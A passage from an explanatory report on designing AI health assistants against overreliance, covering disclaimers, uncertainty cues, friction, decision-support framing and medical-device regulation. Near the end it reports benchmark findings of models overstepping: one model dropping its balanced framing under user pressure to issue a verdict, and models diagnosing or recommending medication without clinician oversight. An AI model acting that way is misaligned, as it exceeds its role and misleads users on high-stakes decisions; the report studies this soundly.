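After rating the answer, participants learned whether it was correct, and the differences between indicators disappeared. Trust fell by 1.42 points on average when the answer was wrong and rose by only 0.45 when it was right. Wrong answers with high confidence reduced trust the most, so Warren and colleagues suggest that designers be conservative with confidence labels. In ordinary use, though, people don't immediately learn whether an answer is correct, and a patient may find out that a dose was wrong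 only after taking it.

Another problem with percentages is that people interpret them differently. In the interviews, some thought the percentage was the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was right, or how closely the answer followed its source. One person assumed that high confidence meant the system had already double-checked, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". A label that discourages checking could increase the harm it was supposed to prevent, so the label should at least explain what the number measures.

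### Showing the evidence without a click

Many people never open a link, so a product can show the evidence on the screen. Several of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed wanted excerpts from the source so they could see which passage supported a claim. The health assistant could quote the line about dosage from the drug's leaflet under its answer.

*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for users to check claims that come from data, where there is no web page to cite. The paper's chatbot analyzes records of what visitors do on a shopping site. If it reports that 31.3% of a group of visitors abandoned their carts, the user can hover over the number to see which visits the system selected and how it calculated the figure.

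They tested this in two experiments, each with 90 people whose jobs involved data analysis. Participants rated the accuracy of ten statements from −3 to +3. One group saw only the statements, another saw them with the code behind them, and a third saw them with the panel of analysis steps already open. In the first experiment, all ten statements were correct, and both the code and the panel raised the ratings. In the second, four were wrong, including one that gave a figure for all age groups as if it applied only to people aged 45 to 70.

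| What people saw | Average rating of correct statements | Average rating of wrong statements |
|---|---|---|
| Statement only | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| Statement and code | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| Statement and panel | 2.79 | −2.17 |

The panel's result for wrong statements is impressive but hard to interpret, because Law and colleagues marked the errors in red for this group, without any mistakes. A real fact-checker would miss some errors and flag some correct statements.

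The results from the group that saw code are better evidence for displaying sources. Nothing in the code was marked in red, and half of the group had little or no programming experience. Even so, the group rated wrong statements 1.6 points lower on average than people who saw only the statements did, and rated correct statements higher. Visible evidence seems to help even when it is hard to read, at least for people who work with data and are paid to be attentive.

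### When to withhold the answer

Source links are suitable for false statements that readers can check in a minute or two and that will do little damage in the meantime. A lawyer preparing a brief has the time, skill and incentive to look up each case. Someone asking how often to water a snake plant probably doesn't need a link.

Source links suit drug doses much less well. If the health assistant answered 1,000 questions about doses and got 20 wrong, about 16 people would accept the wrong dose without sources on the screen and about 14 with them, at the rates Kim and colleagues found for replies without explanations. Patients may be more careful than people answering trivia questions, but the links would have to work far better than they did in the experiment to be enough on their own.

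Never giving doses would prevent all 20 errors but also withhold 980 correct answers, and some of those users would get a dose from a less reliable source. A more selective rule is to give a dose only when the system has found a passage in a reliable source that states it for that drug and that kind of patient. Otherwise, the assistant can say that it found no reliable figure and refer the user to the leaflet or a pharmacist. Under this rule, software or a person has to compare the passage with the claim before the user sees either.

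A rule that requires a link under every answer may produce links that merely look relevant, like the random citations in the experiment by Ding and colleagues. Requiring the system to drop any claim it can't support is safer. The hallucination rates show that some models decline most of the questions they can't answer, while others usually guess. A team that builds on a model that usually guesses needs a separate check, because it can't rely on the model to decline.

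Withholding unsupported claims is also the better choice when users have no time to check them. Someone with chest pain, for example, shouldn't be comparing sources, so the assistant should give the emergency number first and leave out any reassurance it can't support.

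## Disclaimers, expressed uncertainty and friction against overreliance

A system that drops the claims it can't support will still let some errors through. If one user checks a wrong dose with her pharmacist and another takes it without checking, a team that tracks only the accuracy of answers will count the two cases as the same. Overreliance therefore needs its own category, with measures that aim to change the user's behavior.

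### Measuring appropriate reliance

The usual goal is appropriate reliance, which means that users accept correct output and reject incorrect output. To measure it, a team needs to track how often users do each.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had people answer each question alone, then see advice from an AI and answer again. They counted only the cases where the first answer differed from the advice, because someone who already agrees with the AI doesn't have to decide whether to rely on it. They then compared the two rates:

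*Appropriate reliance ratio = share who accept correct advice ÷ share who accept wrong advice*

A ratio of 1 means that people follow the advice equally often whether it is right or wrong. A higher ratio means they can tell the difference to some extent.

The ratio can improve while the product gets worse. In this invented example, the health assistant answers 1,000 questions, 900 of them correctly, and a new warning makes users more suspicious of everything:

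| | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 810 of 900 (90%) | 720 of 900 (80%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 70 of 100 (70%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Appropriate reliance ratio | 1.29 | 1.60 |

The warning stops 20 people from accepting a wrong answer and leads 90 to reject a right one. It is worth having only if accepting a wrong answer is at least 4.5 times as bad as rejecting a right one. If the assistant were right only half the time, a warning that changed the same percentages of decisions would stop 100 people from accepting a wrong answer and lead 50 to reject a right one.

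Bo and colleagues, like several other experimenters, gave wrong advice about half the time because they needed plenty of errors to measure both rates. Anyone who judges measures only by the total number of correct decisions in such an experiment will overrate those that make people distrust everything.

### Microsoft's overreliance framework

Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Framework*, by Passi, Dhanorkar and colleagues (2025), guides product teams through judging the risk, choosing a measure and testing it. It is for products that base their answers on a reliable source, such as a specialist database or a web search.

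The team first looks at what kinds of mistakes the AI makes, how often it makes them, and how easily users can spot them. Frequent mistakes give users more chances to accept one, but users may find it harder to notice mistakes that are rare. If the health assistant improved from 90% to 99% correct, it would make a tenth as many errors, but its users might stop looking for them.

The second factor is the impact of accepting a mistake, which depends on the stakes. The third factor is the user. People are more likely to over-rely if they know little about AI or the subject, are new to the task, or generally trust AI highly. A woman with her first prescription in pregnancy probably fits at least two of these descriptions. Microsoft suggests that the team imagine the news headline if things went wrong, such as "Company Loses Millions After Relying on Faulty GenAI Product Data".

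The team then works towards three design goals from *Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI* (Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues, 2025). The paper bases them on obstacles to appropriate reliance found in several studies.

| Goal | Example measures | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Give users a realistic idea of the AI | Introductions on first use, disclaimers, expressions of uncertainty | Whether users know what the AI can do and what mistakes it makes |
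| Signal when to verify | Highlighting of uncertain words, confirmation steps, time to think | Whether users understand that they need to review the output |
| Make verification easier | Sources and explanations | How accurately and quickly users work, and how satisfied they are |

Microsoft warns that many of these measures can backfire, as when explanations raise trust in wrong answers. The framework describes overreliance as an unsolved problem and doesn't rank the measures by how well they work. The lack of a ranking is justified, because experiments on disclaimers, expressed uncertainty and friction have had mixed results.

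### Whether disclaimers change anything

Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, argues that a disclaimer can make people trust the AI more, because an admission of limits looks honest.

The study had 52 participants, who read short paragraphs of advice on finance, health or AI. Each paragraph had either no disclaimer, a small one at the end, a bold one at the end or a banner at the top. Half of the responses were to paragraphs with persuasive phrases such as "experts recommend". Participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they trusted the paragraph, how likely it was to be correct and how much the disclaimer had influenced their opinion. This produced 378 sets of ratings.

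Average trust was 3.94. Health paragraphs scored highest, at 4.15, compared with 3.85 for finance and 3.84 for AI, and the persuasive phrases made little difference. The disclaimer's influence was rated 3.23 on average for small print, 3.26 for the banner and 3.40 for bold text, but placement had no statistically significant effect. People who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12, so most of the rating in the other groups can't have been the effect of a disclaimer.

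The evidence for the paradox in the title comes from written comments. One participant said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations and increased their confidence in the information. Todkar also reports signs of "banner blindness", where people ignore a notice they have seen too often. But this rests on a rating of 3.11 for AI paragraphs with the banner, only 0.01 points below the rating with no disclaimer.

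A more basic problem is that the study's paragraphs weren't deliberately wrong. High trust in sound general advice isn't overconfidence, so the ratings can't show whether a disclaimer stops anyone from accepting an error. The three subjects are also hard to compare, because the disclaimer on the AI paragraphs described them as "general information about AI systems" and GPT-4 drafted the paragraphs on all three. The study is therefore weak evidence for the paradox, though the paradox may be real.

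Bo and colleagues came closer to a proper test. They gave 400 people two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and two photographs of jars in which to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans. Some people got plain advice from GPT-4o, and some got the same advice with a line that began "Remember to verify this information". Others saw the uncertain words highlighted, or got the reasoning without the final answer. On the logic questions, people who had first disagreed with the AI responded as follows:

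| Form of the advice | Accepted correct advice | Accepted wrong advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Without the final answer | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

The disclaimer was the only measure that significantly improved the ratio. This is a surprisingly good result for one sentence, but it may not hold up, because it rests on two logic questions and the disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio for the jars. Participants had also worked out their own answers before seeing the advice, so they had something to compare it with. Someone who asks the health assistant about a drug usually has no such answer. In Liao and Sundar's experiment, where people also had no answer of their own, a warning icon alone did not lower trust in false health information.

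Microsoft's design review automatically fails a product whose disclaimer appears on only some screens. This rule is strict given how little evidence supports disclaimers.

### How often chatbots still show medical disclaimers

Medical disclaimers have become less common in chatbots' answers. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) put 500 common patient questions, three times each, to models released from 2022 to 2025. The share of answers stating that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

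The decline is large, but it is measured from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The yearly averages also hide big differences between models. Among the 2024 models, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 2.5%.

Newer models still vary just as widely. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,055 answers from 41 models to questions about mental health treatment and found a disclaimer in 11% of them. Twenty-one models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, included one in fewer than 2% of their answers, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus did so in 91%. There was no clear pattern by developer or generation.

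The two studies asked different questions, so the 11% doesn't mean that disclaimers have come back since 2025. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was in both, gave a disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers about mental health in the first study. In the second, its rate varied with whether the question seemed to come from a clinician, a carer or a patient, but never exceeded 24%. Questions about medication had the fewest disclaimers of any type in the first study (2.5%) and the most in the second (21%). Evidently a team can't predict how often a model will warn its users without testing it on the questions those users ask.

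Both groups of researchers also accessed the models through the developers' programming interfaces, so they would have missed any notice that an app shows below the chat box. A company that builds its own app on one of these models has to add such a notice itself.

Sharma and colleagues consider the decline dangerous and want a disclaimer in every medical answer. How dangerous it is depends on how well disclaimers work, which is doubtful. Models also still often tell people to see a doctor. Flathers and colleagues found advice to consult a professional in 85% of the answers, and in 95% when the question came from a patient or carer. The 85% may be somewhat high, because a language model did the counting. In a sample where it found such advice in 85% of answers, human coders found it in 74%. "Ask your pharmacist about this dose" is probably more useful than "I am not a doctor", because it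 tells the user what to do next.

### Putting uncertainty into words

Expressed uncertainty applies to a particular answer or part of one, unlike a disclaimer. Like a confidence label, it is useful only to the extent that it is accurate.

The wording of an answer strongly affects how much people rely on it. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) compared two hedges in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*. According to *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than "there is an uncertainty, but..." did. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports figures for more phrases. People relied on the answer 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% after "I would answer it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's".

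The phrase "I'm pretty sure it's" scored only 52%, lower than "I would answer it's", which doesn't mention confidence at all. So an answer that doesn't mention confidence may still sound fairly confident, and a phrase meant to reassure people can reassure them less than a neutral one. The figures are rough, though. They are all multiples of 4%, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase.

These results show that a model can lower reliance by sounding unsure, but not that this improves people's decisions. A hedge will also make people less likely to follow correct advice, such as the right dose of a medicine.

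### Highlighting uncertain words

A visual display can convey uncertainty more precisely than a sentence. Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, four of them right and four wrong. The participants had degrees and experience with chatbots but no medical jobs, and they could follow links or search the web. One group saw only the answer. A second also saw a bar with one uncertainty score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, with a score for each. The fourth saw individual words shaded red, with darker shades for less certain words.

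| What people saw | Accepted a correct answer | Accepted a wrong answer | Got the question right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| One score | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Diagram of the reasoning | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

No display significantly improved accuracy. The shaded words made people agree with the AI more often overall, the opposite of what a warning is meant to do. People who saw the diagram clicked on links less often than people who saw no uncertainty display (32% against 56%) and searched the web less often (25% against 34%), so the diagram seems to have taken the place of checking. One person Warren and colleagues interviewed about confidence labels had described the same reaction.

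One problem is that the shading shows how unlikely each word was according to the language model, not how likely the statement is to be false. A model could split its probability between "usually" and "often", then assign a high probability to the wrong number of milligrams. "Usually" would be shaded red and the wrong number would stay white, which a reader might take as a sign that the number is correct.

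The signals in this experiment were also poor. Villavicencio and colleagues chose not to select answers with good uncertainty estimates, because they wanted to reproduce the overconfidence of real models. Better estimates might give better results, but a small company that builds on someone else's model has to use the estimates it can get.

Highlighting had nearly the reverse effect in Bo and colleagues' study, at least on the logic questions. It cut acceptance of wrong advice from 56% to 38%. Acceptance of correct advice also fell, from 66% to 52%, though that drop could be due to chance. One possible reason for the reversal is that their participants had already committed to an answer and could treat red highlighting as an excuse to keep it. People who turn to an AI first have no answer of their own to keep. Participants also rated highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful than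 the same advice without highlighting.

### Making people think first

Friction makes the user do something before she can go on, so it doesn't depend on her noticing a warning. If the step makes people think about the decision, researchers call it a cognitive forcing function. Doctors already use such steps, for instance a checklist or a pause before a diagnosis.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient that was highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI, which was right three times out of four, suggested which ingredient to remove and what to use instead. Some people saw the suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others had to click to see it, wait 30 seconds for it or make their own choice first.

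When the AI picked the wrong ingredient to remove, people shown its suggestion immediately went along with it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people with friction. The three kinds of friction did not differ significantly. But people did much better on these questions without an AI. They found the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 27% with friction and 8% with immediate suggestions.

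Friction also did not improve overall performance. People identified the right ingredient 57% of the time with it and 56% without it. They did much better when the AI was wrong, so the averages imply that they did slightly worse when it was right, with their success falling from about 72% to about 67%. Friction made people more independent of the AI, which led some of them to reject good advice.

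Friction didn't help everyone equally either. Buçinca and colleagues measured how much each person enjoys mental effort. When the AI was wrong, friction raised the share of fully correct replacements from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy it. Among those who don't, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Both groups improved by similar amounts on the easier task of finding the ingredient to remove.

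What friction makes people think about may matter more than how long it delays them. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan and draft for a writing task. Before judging the draft, some answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some considered what would happen if a step changed, and some did both. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not increase mental effort. Doing both seemed no better and possibly worse. Yet people found the "what if" questions more helpful, so a team that chose between the two by asking users would have picked the less effective one.

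### Seventy-three kinds of friction

In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) collected 73 designs for slowing people down from 24 papers published over the previous five years. Many come from social media and from apps that help people put down their phones. Most make the user contribute something, restrict access to content or change how the system presents it. The collection is a source of ideas, but inclusion in it doesn't mean that a design works.

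Chen and Gero built two chatbots for each of these approaches:

| Approach | Chatbot | How it slows the user down |
|---|---|---|
| Make the user contribute | Think Multiplier | The prompt must have at least 20 words, and the reply is about half as long as the prompt |
| Make the user contribute | User Echo | The user drafts a tentative answer before the AI replies |
| Restrict access | Hold Reveal | The reply is blurred unless the user holds down four keys at once |
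| Restrict access | Timer Lockout | The user moves a slider to see the reply for 15 seconds |
| Change the output | Less is More | The AI replies with one sentence at a time |
| Change the output | Elenchus | The AI replies only with questions |

They dropped some earlier ideas, such as shaking text and random capital letters, because these only made the replies harder to read.

Twenty-four people then wrote one short paragraph with each of the six chatbots, one with ordinary ChatGPT and one with no AI. All six kinds of friction made people feel more strongly that the writing was their own, and all but User Echo helped them remember it. But all six also increased the workload and took longer than ordinary ChatGPT. On average, people finished faster with no AI than with any of the six, so it is unclear why anyone would choose to use one.

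Some people got around the friction. One participant padded prompts with strings of repeated letters to reach 20 words, and another pasted in the AI's earlier replies. Others objected to the timing of the help. Elenchus was useful to people who were still forming an opinion, but it annoyed a participant who had already decided what to argue and wanted supporting facts.

Chen and Gero did not test whether people accepted wrong answers. People who feel ownership of an answer may read it more carefully, but they can also feel ownership of a mistake. User Echo is probably the most promising of the six for the health assistant, because it resembles the version in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment in which people made their own choice first. Hold Reveal would be a poor way to show instructions to someone holding a sick child.

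### What the user pays

Lost time is the easiest drawback to measure. In the jar task, people who got the reasoning without the final number had to do the last calculation themselves. Relative to the time they took on their first attempt, they spent almost twice as long on the advice as people who got plain advice.

Many participants ignored the advice instead. Bo and colleagues counted any move towards the AI's number as reliance, and by that measure leaving out the final number lowered acceptance of bad advice from 85% to 57% and of good advice from 91% to 67%. If the health assistant were right nine times out of ten and had the same effect on its users, they would accept about three fewer wrong answers and reject about 22 more right ones for every 100 answers it gave.

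Friction that annoys users can also hurt the company, since people can switch to a product without it. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people rated the versions with friction as more complex. Those who trusted and liked a system more also tended to do worse when it was wrong. Satisfaction scores are therefore a bad guide to whether a measure against overreliance is working, and may be higher for measures that work less well.

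Habituation could be the most serious problem, but these experiments were too short to measure it. Participants spent between about ten minutes and an hour on them, whereas a patient may use the health assistant every week for years. Bo and colleagues warn of "alarm fatigue", in which people learn to ignore a warning that is usually unnecessary. An accurate model makes this worse, because nearly all warnings on its answers will be unnecessary.

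### When to interrupt

The obvious way to reduce these drawbacks is to interrupt people less often. Designers have proposed several triggers for interruptions, but none of the experiments compared any of these with constant friction.

Products can let users choose whether to have this friction. Several of Chen and Gero's participants wanted to switch between questions and direct answers, and since July 2025 ChatGPT has had an optional Study Mode that works through problems step by step. An optional mode suits students who want to learn, but it is a weak safeguard against overreliance because the people who switch it on are likely to be the ones who already check the AI's answers.

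Another option, which Bo and colleagues suggest, is to show a warning only when the system is likely to be wrong. This would keep warnings rare enough to be informative. But it depends on the same uncertainty estimates that helped people so little in the medical experiment, and it misses every mistake the model makes with confidence. Users who learned that the assistant warns them about doubtful answers might also trust an answer more because it came without a warning.

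The stakes are a more dependable trigger because the system only needs to recognize what the question is about. Sharma and colleagues similarly recommend disclaimers that adapt to the seriousness of the case. If 50 of every 1,000 questions to the health assistant concern doses, a 30-second step before every answer would take users more than eight hours per 1,000 questions, compared with 25 minutes if the step appeared only before answers about doses. Distrust also does less damage with questions about doses, provided that a user who doubts the answer can easily call a pharmacist. In the experiments, people who rejected the AI's advice often had only their own guess to fall back on.

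A step that users complete before seeing a dose should also give them something useful to do. The assistant could ask the user for the strength printed on the packet, how many weeks pregnant she is and what her doctor told her to take. She would then have a figure of her own to compare with the answer, and the model would have details that, as Bean and colleagues found, users often leave out of their first messages to chatbots. Nobody has tested this step, and some people will type in anything to get past it, but those who fill it in honestly will get a better answer.

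## Decision-support framing for high-stakes advice

Decision-support framing presents a product's output as options, evidence or a second opinion, and leaves the decision to a named person who can check that output. It changes the answer itself, whereas friction slows the user down but can leave the answer sounding like an order. Designers mostly use this framing where someone could lose their health, money, job or liberty because of a bad decision.

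### One dose, two screens

Suppose the pregnant woman asks the health assistant how much labetalol to take for her blood pressure. The assistant has found a starting dose of 100 mg twice a day in the drug's leaflet, and it could show the figure in either of these ways:

| Part of the screen | As a verdict | As support for a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Main line | "Take 100 mg twice a day" | "The leaflet gives 100 mg twice a day as the usual starting dose" |
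| Alternatives | None | Reasons a doctor might choose another dose or drug |
| Basis | A link at the bottom | The sentence from the leaflet, beside the figure |
| Gaps | None | "I don't know your blood pressure or your other medicines" |
| Who decides | Not mentioned | The pharmacist whose name she has entered |
| Button | "Set a reminder" | "Send this question to my pharmacist" |

Both screens show the same number, but the verdict screen presents the decision as already made, most obviously in its button, and a disclaimer underneath wouldn't change that.

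Decision-support framing also needs someone who is able to decide. In a hospital version, a doctor reads the screen and can compare the dose with what she knows about the patient. In the public version, the woman may be the only person who sees the screen. The button that sends her question to the pharmacist matters more than the pharmacist's name, because the name doesn't help unless the pharmacist gets the question.

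Emergencies are an exception. Someone with the symptoms of a stroke needs an instruction to call an ambulance, not three options to weigh.

### Four criteria in US law

In the United States, the difference between a verdict and support can decide whether software counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some clinical decision support software from regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current, non-binding guidance on the exemption. A software function has to meet all four of these criteria:

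1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyze medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them when she decides about a patient.

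The third criterion separates options from directives. A list of treatments for a doctor to consider passes, even if the software ranks them, while a specific diagnosis or treatment order fails. Since January 2026, however, the FDA has not intended to enforce its device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria. For example, software may recommend one particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's summary, *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices*, lists this exception among the main changes from the 2022 version.

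The exception is reasonable, because adding two poor options to a good one would only make the screen harder to use. But a single recommendation looks much like a verdict, so the protection depends largely on whether the doctor can check that recommendation.

Two of the FDA's examples show how much a display must include to meet the fourth criterion. In both, software searches a database of clinical studies and gives a doctor a ranked list of treatments, with no time pressure. One program, for cancer, is exempt because it shows the full study reports, summarizes the strength of each study, identifies the studies that best match the patient and displays the warnings from each drug's label. The other, for depression, is a device because it leaves out the full reports, the warnings and any indication of which studies match the patient best.

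The FDA also recommends a plain-language account of how the developer built and tested the algorithm, and a notice when expected patient information is missing. It warns against information overload and suggests starting with the details that matter most to the decision. In some cases, developers may need to test with users whether the review works.

These recommendations are hard to meet with a large language model. The developer can show the doctor the guideline that the model retrieved, which gives her something to check. But nobody can yet reliably explain to her in plain language why the model recommended one treatment over another, and the model's own explanation may not give the real reason.

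Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion because the professional probably won't have time to review anything. The FDA calls overreliance on automated suggestions "automation bias" and says it increases under time pressure. Automation bias includes both following bad advice and failing to act because the software gave no prompt. So software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble can avoid device regulation, but software that predicts an event within the next 24 hours can't.

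In 2022 the FDA counted time pressure against software under the third criterion too, according to JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*. The agency dropped that condition in its revision of January 6, 2026, and reissued the guidance on January 29 to delete a leftover reference to it. Critics of the 2022 version thought the FDA had added conditions with no basis in the law, according to the law firm Covington (2026). Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) complain in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency made more than minor changes in the revision without asking for public comment, which is unusual.

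None of this exempts the public version of the health assistant. Software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device however careful the wording, although the FDA chooses not to regulate some low-risk functions under other policies. Regulation of generative AI has barely begun. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reports that consumer tools are multiplying but that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way.

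### The regulators' grid

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world, treats framing as a matter of degree. Its *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) sorts software by the seriousness of the patient's condition and the role of the software's output into four categories, from I (lowest potential impact on patients) to IV (highest).

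| Condition | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives care | Output informs care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

The software's output "treats or diagnoses" if someone will use it to act immediately or soon. It "drives" care if it guides the next test or treatment, and "informs" care if it offers options or background that won't trigger action soon. For example, software that diagnoses whether a skin lesion is malignant is in category IV. Software that photographs the lesion over time, to add to the other information a doctor uses, is in category III.

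The pregnant woman's question probably belongs in the critical row, which covers fragile patients. A condition in the serious row also moves up to critical when lay people use the software without professional support. If the assistant tells her what to take, its answer falls into category III or IV, depending on whether a regulator sees it as an aid to treatment or as treatment. If the assistant only tells her what the leaflet contains and what to ask the pharmacist, its answer falls into category II, the lowest category in the critical row.

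The grid's weakness is that the category depends on what the developer says the software is for. A developer can describe an answer as information, but if users act on it straight away, its real role is closer to treatment.

Regulators can also disagree about nearly identical products. IMDRF puts an app that calculates insulin doses for diabetic patients in category II, reasoning that treatment isn't normally time-critical. The FDA describes a nearly identical app as supporting time-critical decisions. Under IMDRF's rule about lay users, the app should arguably be in category III unless a professional supports the patient. IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) adds detail on how to describe software and its risks but keeps the grid.

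In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices that uses a similar pair of axes. According to Covington (2026), one axis ranges from software that only informs to software that acts by itself, and the other measures the consequences of relying on a wrong output. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that software for patients may need stronger controls than software for clinicians, because patients are less able to recognize errors. The paper doesn't change policy. In *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency describes it as a way to gather early comments. The comment period closed on October 19.

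### Company rules and the EU AI Act

AI companies also require human review in the usage policies their customers accept. Anthropic's September 2025 policy applies this requirement to consumer-facing uses in law, health care, insurance, finance, employment, housing and some other fields. A qualified professional must review the advice or decision before it reaches the consumer, and the business must disclose that AI helped produce it. OpenAI's October 2025 policy prohibits tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice, "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". It also prohibits automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review. Google's December 2024 policy requires human supervision of automated decisions that could damage people's rights in fields such as employment, health care and finance.

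Anthropic's rule is the clearest about timing. Taken literally, it would require a professional to read each answer before a public health assistant could give medical guidance, which would change the product substantially. OpenAI's "appropriate involvement" is easier to comply with but harder to verify. None of these rules specifies how long the reviewer should spend or what she needs to see.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. A separate article requires the organization that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

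These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

### What professionals do with wrong advice

All of these rules assume that a professional will catch the AI's mistakes. Trials with doctors suggest that many mistakes get through.

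Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. Those doctors averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the doctors who got sound recommendations.

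Experience only partly protects people from wrong AI advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced group chose the correct category 79.7% of the time and the most experienced group 82.3%. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 19.8% and 45.5%.

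People who make the final decision can also fail to benefit from good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult cases. The median score was 76% for doctors who could use GPT-4 and 74% for those with only their usual resources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Today's models are much stronger, so an unhelpful review step may now harm patients more than it did then.

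These trials tested doctors using an AI but didn't compare ways of framing its advice. The closest thing to a test of framing is Bo and colleagues' version without a final answer, which didn't significantly improve appropriate reliance. Nobody seems to have shown that presenting options instead of a verdict makes professionals better at telling good advice from bad.

### How a conversation turns support into a verdict

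In a chat, the system also has to maintain the framing when a user wants a straight answer. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, tested this with simulated users. They wrote 809 metrics, each describing one good or bad behavior, and built six scenarios for each metric. A language model simulated the user for up to six turns with each of ten other models, producing 48,540 conversations. Another model judged whether the behavior had occurred.

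In one conversation, a user was choosing between a stable job with no prospects and an offer in another city, with better prospects but higher housing costs and less time with family and friends. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra first gave a framework for comparing the two and asked what the user could afford and how easily they could reverse the move. After the user grew frustrated and demanded a definite answer, the model replied, "Turn down this offer." When the user challenged this change in approach, the model said it had sounded too certain and went back to discussing the trade-offs.

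Terra had the best overall scores of the ten models, so weakness alone doesn't explain the mistake. A team that read only the final answer would also have missed it.

In the health results, the models were again better at giving support than at stopping there. In conversations about physical health, they showed desirable behaviors 72.9% of the time but avoided undesirable ones only 34.9% of the time, and the second figure ranged from 8.3% to 59.5% across models. Most failures involved overstepping, such as making a diagnosis or recommending medication without a clinician's oversight. On metrics for giving information while leaving the decision to the user, the models showed desirable behaviors 47.1% of the time and avoided undesirable ones 25.6% of the time.

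These rates overstate how often ordinary conversations go wrong, because Archiwaranguprok and colleagues told the simulated users to provoke failures and to keep trying after a refusal. Their reviewers rated about 71% of a sample as putting significant or extreme pressure on the model. The automated judge also makes mistakes, though it agreed with the majority of outside experts in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. Some users who ask for a direct opinion about a job are entitled to one. A confident answer about a prescription is more worrying, because the model lacks facts that a doctor would check.

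The job-offer case is a reason for a design team to build the framing into the screen as well as the model's instructions. Even if a user argues the model out of its careful wording, a fixed panel will still show the leaflet's text, the missing information and the button for the pharmacist. The team should also test whole conversations with impatient users and check every turn.

### When the human only takes the blame

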